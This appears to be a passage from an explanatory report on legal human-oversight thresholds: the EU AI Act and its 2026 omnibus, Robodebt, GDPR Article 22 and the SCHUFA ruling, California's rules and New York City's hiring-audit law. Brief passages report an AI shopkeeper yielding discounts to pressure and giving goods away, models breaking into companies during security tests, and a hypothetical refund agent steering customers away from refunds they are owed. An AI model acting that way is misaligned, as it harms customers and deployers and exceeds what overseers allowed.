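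Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasons before they sell or start using the system, and they must register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask for the reasons later, so a wrong decision may go unnoticed for some time.

### What the bank must build and what its staff must do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while the systems are in use. It lists what the overseers must be able to do:

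| Ability | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Know that the old loan records include few freelancers, so their scores are less reliable |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much | Notice that an officer has confirmed every refusal for a month |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 0.12 means a 12% predicted chance of default |
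| Disregard or override the output | Grant a loan despite a bad score |
| Stop the system | Switch it off after a faulty update |

None of this requires a person to approve each result. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that Article 14 requires that a human "be able to override", not that one be present. The bank could therefore let the score trigger refusals directly and still comply with Article 14, although data protection law may restrict such fully automated decisions.

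The AI Act sets a specific level of human involvement only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

For everything else, Article 14(3) requires oversight that matches the risks, the context of use and the system's level of autonomy. An officer who decides on each loan might need a screen that shows which facts lowered the score, and enough time to read it. If refusals go out automatically, no officer would read that screen first, so the bank would need alerts when refusals suddenly increase, regular checks of a sample, and a quick way to reverse mistakes. The bank has a duty of oversight whatever the model's level of autonomy, but that level affects what the duty involves. The bank makes the first judgement about both the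 level of autonomy and the oversight measures.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to overlook, but officers won't use even an excellent override function if they have to spend an hour explaining each override to a manager. Because the bank built its own model, it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

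### The results for the three systems

| Test | Benefits calculator | Loan model | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does Annex I or III include it? | Annex III lists the use, but only for AI systems | Yes, as credit scoring | No |
| Does the exemption apply? | Not relevant | No, because the model profiles people | Not relevant |
| Is there an Article 14 duty? | No | Yes | No |
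| Is there an Article 26 duty? | No | Yes | No |

Annex III lists the benefits calculator's use almost word for word, since the program decides who gets a benefit and how much. But the annex covers only AI systems, and the calculator isn't one because officials wrote all of its rules. If it had used some machine learning for the same purpose, it would have been high-risk. If the welfare office added a model that predicts which families are misreporting their income, and used it to reduce payments, that model would almost certainly be subject to all the duties.

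An inference engine might have the same effect as machine learning. Article 10 of the Act has a special rule for high-risk systems that don't involve training a model, so legislators evidently expected some to exist. The benefits calculator could be one if it were rewritten as an expert system.

The refund agent is an AI system, but Annex III does not list settling customers' complaints. The shop sells lamps and coffee machines, so its refunds would also be hard to call an essential service. Some duties still apply. Since August 2026, the agent's provider has had to make sure that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The software firm and the shop must also support their staff's understanding of AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that, beyond such general rules, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for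 systems outside the high-risk class.

This result depends on how the software firm sells the agent. Suppose the firm advertised it as a digital employee for any office job. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertisements show the agent ranking job applicants. The firm would then have to meet Article 14 even if every customer used the agent only for refunds.

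The draft isn't binding, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

The shop can also change whether the agent is high-risk. If the manager starts using the refund agent to rank job applicants, which is a listed use, the shop changes the agent's intended purpose. Under Article 25, the shop then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the design duties itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore advises providers to ask "what will deployers use our agent for" rather than whether their technology is high-risk.

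The outcome is less clear if the agent starts ranking applicants on its own because their letters arrive in the same mailbox as the complaints. Article 25 applies when a deployer or some other party modifies the intended purpose, and it seems to be written on the assumption that only people change what a system is for. The agent isn't a party, and the manager did nothing. One could argue that the manager accepted the new use by reading the rankings, but until someone reads them, the system has a listed use that nobody intended.

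### When the duties begin, and what the 2026 omnibus changed

As of December 2026, no system has to meet Article 14. The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The legislators' main reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

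| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Product types (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The omnibus left the text of Articles 14 and 26 alone, and it didn't add any uses to Annex III or remove any. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU mainly bought itself time. (Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so this is a complaint that the omnibus did too little to relax it.)

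The delay matters because the Act mostly exempts systems already in use when the high-risk duties take effect. If a private bank starts using its loan model in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the duties never apply to that model. If the bank started using it five weeks later, the model would need full oversight. The omnibus doesn't settle whether retraining the model on newer loans is a significant change of design. It would be odd not to count retraining, at least when it greatly changes the model's decisions about applicants, but a bank could argue that it changed only the model's weights, not its design.

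For products, the omnibus narrows the term "safety component". Software that serves only efficiency, convenience or automation no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people or property. For example, a lift program that predicts where passengers are waiting would normally fall outside the term. This is another sign that autonomy isn't what makes a product high-risk, since a component can automate a great deal without being a safety component.

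The European Union also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so Article 14 no longer applies directly to, for example, the software that stops a warehouse robot before it hits someone. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design duties, including oversight, and a few others, but they need not reflect Article 26. The robot's manufacturer will therefore still have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act will no longer require the warehouse to assign a trained person to do it. Workplace safety law may fill some of this gap.

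For the remaining products, the Commission can limit the design duties, including those in Article 14, where another safety law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases. This power doesn't extend to Article 26 either, so the deployer's duties stay the same.

### Where the degree of autonomy counts

Autonomy also matters when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III. One of the eleven criteria in Article 7(2) is how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm. Others include how heavily people depend on the outcome, whether they are in a weak position, and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

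This criterion refers to human involvement, not instructions. Constant supervision can count in a system's favour here, but not under the definition of an AI system. Autonomy is only one of eleven factors, and Wagner's harmless chess program would score high on it but low on nearly all the others.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can add or modify a use only within the areas that Annex III already lists, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the existing uses. It could perhaps add an agent that decides which households lose their electricity for not paying, because electricity is plausibly an essential private service. It could not add the refund agent, however autonomous the agent became, unless the Parliament and the Council amended the Act. The Commission must review the list every year and can suggest such an amendment then.

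The other place is Annex XIII, which concerns general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the refund agent. Some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which comes from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its number of business users, and an evaluation of its capabilities that considers its "level of autonomy" and the tools it can access.

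"Autonomy" can't mean quite the same thing here as in Article 7. A model that hasn't yet been built into a product has no manager who approves payments or watches a log. The Commission would presumably have to measure how long the model can work without help, which is closer to what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency. A model could score high on that measure and still end up in a product that asks for permission at every step.

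As a result, the company that made the model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties may make the refund agent safer, but they don't give the shop manager a way to switch it off.

### Robodebt, or harm by fixed rules

It matters that the benefits calculator falls outside the AI Act's oversight rules, because hand-written rules can hurt people. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a program to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits and to demand the money back.

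Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual income figures. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year and claimed no benefits. The student then lost the job, claimed benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reported no income. The program would spread the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars each. It would then flag 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 dollars as unreported income, and the student would have to find old payslips to disprove it.

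Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually checked with employers first. Robodebt removed most of those checks, and the agency went from roughly 20,000 reviews a year to roughly 20,000 a week. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.73 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, an average of about 4,000 dollars each. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from some 381,000 of them. It repaid the money and agreed to pay 112 million dollars in compensation, then another 475 million in September 2025.

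Reclaiming benefits is one of the uses in Annex III. Yet a European Robodebt would have no duties under Article 14, because people wrote the rule and the program only divided by 26. It would have a great deal of independence from human involvement and none from instructions. (A lawyer could try to argue that the program "infers" fortnightly income from annual income. But the same would then be true of a program that works out a monthly salary.)

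One reply is that other laws already cover systems that follow fixed rules. Australian courts stopped Robodebt without an AI law, because social security law did not allow the government to prove a debt this way. European welfare offices must follow administrative law whatever software they use, and data protection law restricts some automated decisions regardless of the technique.

This reply is right about who wins in court, but the scheme ran for four years before the government conceded there that such a debt was unlawful. Article 14 applies before a system is in use, so someone would have had to write down when the calculation fails and give staff the power to override it. Almost anyone who knew how casual workers earn money could have seen the problem.

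Still, oversight has limits here. The government's own lawyers had already questioned the method in 2014, but the government went ahead. A trained officer who can override the system can correct a wrong debt but can't do much about a policy of raising debts this way, particularly when the savings are already in the budget.

Legislators could deal with this without bringing every spreadsheet into the AI Act, by extending the oversight duties to any automated system, whether or not it was built with machine learning, for a few uses such as reclaiming benefits. The duties would then cover some harmless calculators, but the burden would probably be light, since a program with readable rules is easy to document. National parliaments could make this change themselves, because software that isn't an AI system is largely outside the Act's common rules.

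### Autonomous agents outside the list

The opposite objection is that nobody has to oversee the refund agent, although it is the most autonomous of the three systems by either kind of independence. Other agents are in the same position. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which extends a June 2025 report by the think tank The Future Society, concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. It warns that systems with a large real-world impact may fall outside the Act's main duties.

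In one experiment, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business in an office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Newer models did better in the same office. But when the system moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a shop is not one of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, so Article 14, which requires human oversight, would not have applied to any of this.

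Defenders of regulating AI systems by their use usually argue that this approach spares harmless ones. Requiring trained overseers for an agent that sends meeting reminders would waste money, however independently the agent works.

The vending machine also supports this defence because its losses fell on the people running it. They had every reason to watch it more closely, and in the second round of the experiment they did use better oversight tools. But when the refund agent talks a customer into accepting a voucher, the customer loses money and the shop saves it. Consumer law still entitles the customer to the refund, and the shop is responsible for what its software does, but someone who is owed 40 euros may not bother to insist. The case for an oversight duty seems strongest where an agent's mistakes are profitable for its deployer, which is a different criterion from both autonomy and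 the areas in Annex III.

Regulating by use also depends on a system having a particular use, which a general-purpose agent may not have. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles for the people involved. They welcome the draft guidelines on general-purpose systems for providing "much-needed clarity", because it had been unclear whether authorities could look beyond the provider's stated purpose.

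The guidelines may also encourage providers to exclude high-risk uses everywhere and leave compliance to their customers. The omnibus makes this more attractive. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to hand over documentation and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that the system must not be changed in this way. A shop that uses the agent to rank applicants anyway would then have to meet a provider's duties without knowing how the agent works. It probably couldn't comply, which would be a good reason not to rank applicants this way, but a small shop may not learn this in time.

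Companies shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines also cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Otherwise, a bank could have one agent collect the documents, a second summarise them and a third compare applicants, and claim that each step is only preparatory.

### Autonomous agents on the list

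Even when an agent has a listed use, the duties may fit it badly. Gardhouse and colleagues imagine an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. One can check a credit score's accuracy by seeing who repays, but the housing agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct answer to compare its decisions with. Without one, it is also hard for overseers to know when to override a decision.

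The housing agent's speed adds to the problem. It might read files, write to landlords and reserve flats in a few minutes. By the time an official looks at the result, a landlord may have turned away another tenant, and overriding the agent's decision won't bring that tenant back. Gardhouse and colleagues find the oversight rules ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that people can oversee agents in advance and still meet Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective. For example, people must be able to inspect the agent, which corresponds to the Act's demand that overseers understand a system's capacities and limits. At the housing office, officials might check the agent's plans and forbid it to reserve a flat without approval, instead of reviewing reservations afterwards.

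This fits the text reasonably well, since Article 14 doesn't specify when people have to intervene. But officials can only forbid actions that someone has thought of. The models that broke into real companies during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did something the testers hadn't anticipated, so officials would presumably still need a way to stop the agent while it runs.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also leaves open who should be responsible for this work. Article 14 addresses the provider, who knows what the agent can do but has never seen the housing office. Article 26 requires the office to assign the overseers. The office knows the landlords and the waiting list but may not know which of the agent's tools could cause problems.

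## Laws that stop applying when a person takes part in the decision

Some laws give loan applicants rights only when a machine decides alone or nearly alone. If a bank officer approves each score from a loan-scoring model, those laws can stop applying, and the applicant then loses these rights. The AI Act's oversight rules still apply to the model.

How much the applicant loses depends on what the officer does. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a month. An officer who reads each file and weighs the score against it might need 20 minutes per applicant, or about 333 hours a month, which is two full-time jobs. An officer who clicks "confirm" every ten seconds needs less than three hours, about 1/120 of that time. If the law requires only that a person take part, either kind of review frees the bank from its duties.

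The bank might also keep its procedure and change only the description, for example by calling the score "one factor among several" in its handbook. Whether either approach works depends on the exact threshold, which differs a good deal between EU, Californian and New York City law.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, as when a website automatically refuses a credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

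A company may still automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision.

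Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 does not require that a system "infers", so it can cover a system that only follows rules written by people. A benefits calculator that applies officials' rules and refuses payments overnight, without anyone reviewing them, could fall under it. The welfare office would then probably need a law authorising it to work this way. If an official properly reviewed each case, Article 22 would not apply.

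A strict reading of "solely" would make the article very easy to avoid, because almost any human contribution would mean the decision was not fully automated.

### How a credit score came to count as the decision

The Court dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that tells businesses how creditworthy people are. Its scores predict, for example, whether someone will repay a loan, on the assumption that people with similar characteristics behave similarly.

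A lender refused a loan to a woman (called OQ in the judgment) after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The court therefore asked whether calculating a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

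The Court of Justice answered yes in December 2023, after checking three conditions. First, there must be a "decision", a term the Court considered broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed for the score. Third, it must significantly affect the person. On this condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. It concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a "determining role".

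The Court also worried that if a score counted only as preparation, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another make the final decision. After the ruling, a loan officer's involvement may come too late to change the score's legal status, because the relevant decision was made when the score was calculated. SCHUFA's scoring must then fall under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law provided one, since it regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

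Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends heavily on how lenders use it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that it was unclear whether a score could be a decision, and that the Court settled this by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description. A lender that refuses 990 of 1,000 people with low scores presumably does so in "almost all" cases, but it is unclear from the judgment whether refusing 700 would be enough. The same SCHUFA score might therefore be a decision at the first lender and only information at the second.

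It is also unclear how far the ruling helps when a bank calculates its own scores. The score may still determine the result, but the judges emphasised that three parties were involved. A bank with its own model knows the weights and makes the final decision, so the gap that concerned the Wiesbaden court is smaller. The bank could argue that the score and its officer's review form a single decision, which is therefore not solely automated.

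### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a data protection package, separate from the omnibus that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

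The member states' governments seem to have resisted changing the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, went to national delegations for a meeting a week later. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop the structural changes. At that point the reform had not changed the article, but the changes could return because a negotiating draft isn't binding.

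Loosening the ban would also have given a bank that automates its refusals less reason to pay a nominal reviewer to click "confirm". Applicants would have lost some protection, but the bank would at least have had to admit that a machine made the decision.

### California: "substantially replace"

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisions, whether or not it is AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which wrote the rules, deleted its definition of artificial intelligence as unnecessary. One commenter argued that the rules shouldn't cover a company that decides solely on the result of a calculator. According to *FSOR Appendix B*, the CPPA's summary of the comments and its replies, the agency disagreed because businesses could otherwise avoid the rules by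 letting an everyday tool decide.

The CPPA's earlier *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) set a lower threshold. It also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", meaning that a person uses its output as a key factor in a decision. The draft would have covered a bank whose loan officer read every file but used the technology's score as a key factor.

In the final version, which the agency's board adopted in July 2025, "facilitate" became "replace". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) calls the resulting definition relatively narrow. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making only if the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that a reviewer counts as involved only if that person does or has all of the following:

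- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews the output and other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision

If the bank's officer fails this test, the bank must tell applicants in advance that it uses the technology, explain its logic on request and let them opt out, with some exceptions, such as for businesses that offer an appeal to a human. The bank has none of these duties if the officer passes. The same rules apply to significant decisions about housing, education, employment and health care. They start on 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

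The agency said it made the change mainly because decisions without human involvement are riskier and a narrower scope makes the rules simpler for businesses. It also considers its approach consistent with the EU's. That is fair if the comparison is with the word "solely" in the EU's law, but the SCHUFA ruling goes further. In the EU, a score that settles nearly every application can count as a decision even if an officer at the lender reads the files, whereas in California the officer's analysis takes the score out of scope, however often the officer agrees with it.

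### New York City: the criterion that counts most

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or evaluate employees for promotion. Its threshold falls between those of California's draft and final rules. To be covered, the software must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it does so when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

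An employer with such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to check how the tool's results differ by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Each violation can cost up to 1,500 dollars a day.

Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a software score (40%), an interview (30%) and references (30%). The law applies because the software counts most. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the interview counts most and the law no longer applies, unless the employer uses the software to screen people out earlier or to overrule someone's decision. Few candidates would notice a difference in the results. The employer might not even need to change how it hires, since interviewers rarely calculate percentages and nobody outside the company can easily check which criterion counted most.

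*Null Compliance*, a study of the law's first months, points out that two employers can use identical models and have different legal duties. This difference can come entirely from how the employers are organised.

The table assumes that the decision is of a kind each law covers.

| Law | What brings the software into scope | If a reviewer just clicks "confirm" | If a reviewer weighs the score with other facts |
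|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | An automated decision, including a score that plays a determining role | In scope | Depends on how far the score settles the result |
| California, 2024 draft | The output is a key factor | In scope | In scope if the score is a key factor |
| California, final rules | No human involvement | In scope | Out of scope |
| New York City | The output decides alone, counts most or overrules other conclusions | In scope | In scope if the score counts most or overrules |

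As written, the laws in all of these places still cover software when a reviewer approves its decisions carelessly, but it is hard to find out whether a reviewer was careless.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The best evidence on avoidance comes from New York. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results, the researchers counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates, including 11 that had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

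The study doesn't show that some 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may have no such software, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit it prefers not to publish, have posted one where the students couldn't find it, or have notified candidates by email. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

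Much depends on employers' own judgement of whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 wrote that it did not. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others announced that they didn't rely solely on such tools, which isn't enough to exempt them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City, so the law evidently changed some behaviour.

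The published audits also look suspiciously good. They compare groups by an impact ratio. If the software selects 30% of one group and 40% of the group with the highest selection rate, the ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. US regulators traditionally treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of 386 published ratios were that low. In a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit a low ratio, so an employer's main risk in publishing one is a discrimination case under other laws.

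This is consistent with deliberate avoidance but doesn't prove it. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. The law was also very new. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 audit reports, still a small number for a city of that size.

Weak enforcement may explain some of the silence. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law, covering the two years from July 2023. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. DLA Piper reports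 that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and that the department agreed to most of the recommendations.

These findings complicate the case against the threshold. An employer that expects no inspection can ignore the law without inventing a human reviewer, and a lower threshold wouldn't have made the hotline work. But the threshold also makes enforcement harder, because an inspector who finds no audit on a company's website must learn how the company weighs its software against its interviews to tell whether it broke the law. *Null Compliance* found that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

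### Why the law might reward human review

These thresholds have a reasonable purpose. Suppose the loan model gives a freelancer a low score because the old records include few freelancers. An officer who reads the file can see a signed two-year contract and approve the loan. Article 22 also provides human intervention as one of the remedies after an automated decision. A bank that reviews every case properly gives all applicants this remedy without a request, so it seems fair to relieve the bank of some duties.

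Human review does not fully replace the protections that lapse when a person takes part in the decision, however. With human review alone, applicants don't learn that the bank used a model or which factors lowered their scores. An officer who handles one file at a time may also miss patterns that appear only across thousands of files, such as lower scores for women than for men with the same income. An annual bias audit can find such patterns, so it is worth keeping even when the reviewers are excellent.

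Critics of the Californian change argued that people over-rely on automated systems, that human oversight hadn't prevented biased results, and that New York employers had already used minimal human involvement to get around Local Law 144. The evidence from New York is too ambiguous to establish that last claim. The CPPA replied that its definition doesn't let businesses "self-certify out of coverage", and that other laws already prohibit discrimination. Both points are about what the law requires, but the critics were mainly concerned with how reviewers use a machine's advice.

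### Telling real review from nominal review

California's three-part test covers the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority. Critics wanted it to require also that reviewers have enough time and resources, and that the developer give them a thorough description of the software's logic. The agency rejected the amendment but replied that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". If courts accept this, an officer who has 96 seconds per file, because 300 files must be reviewed in an eight-hour day, would probably not count as involved in the decision.

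Some commenters wanted a looser test, under which a business would need only a protocol and a reviewer able to analyse results when appropriate, without reviewing each one. They also worried that nobody could review all "relevant" information. The agency kept the word "relevant" but explained that a reviewer need not analyse everything.

The SCHUFA ruling suggests looking at results instead. If low scores lead to refusal in almost all cases, the score is effectively the decision. Results are easier to check than an officer's state of mind, but they can mislead. Suppose the bank's model recommends 1,000 refusals and 50 are wrong. An ideal officer would overturn only those 50 and so agree with the model 95% of the time, which looks much like deference. An officer who overturned 50 refusals at random would agree just as often but would correct only two or three of the mistakes on average.

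Checking which recommendations the officer overturns would be more informative. The bank could slip 20 files with deliberately wrong scores into the officer's normal work and count how many the officer catches. An officer who catches 18 is plainly reading the files. If the officer catches none, the review adds little protection, whatever authority the handbook gives the officer. The method is cheap, but it works only for mistakes that someone already knows how to recognise, and the bank must ensure that no real applicant is harmed by a planted error.

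Even with a good test, the problem seen in New York remains, because the company first decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see that decision. From 2027, a Californian who receives no notice from a bank may not know whether a person reviewed the application or the bank broke the rules. The AI Act handles its exemption for minor tasks somewhat better, because a provider that claims the exemption must document the reasons and register the system. New York could similarly require employers to file a short statement of what each hiring tool they consider out of scope does and how much its output counts. An employer that used such a tool without filing a statement would then be in violation, and an inspector could compare each statement with what the recruiters actually do.
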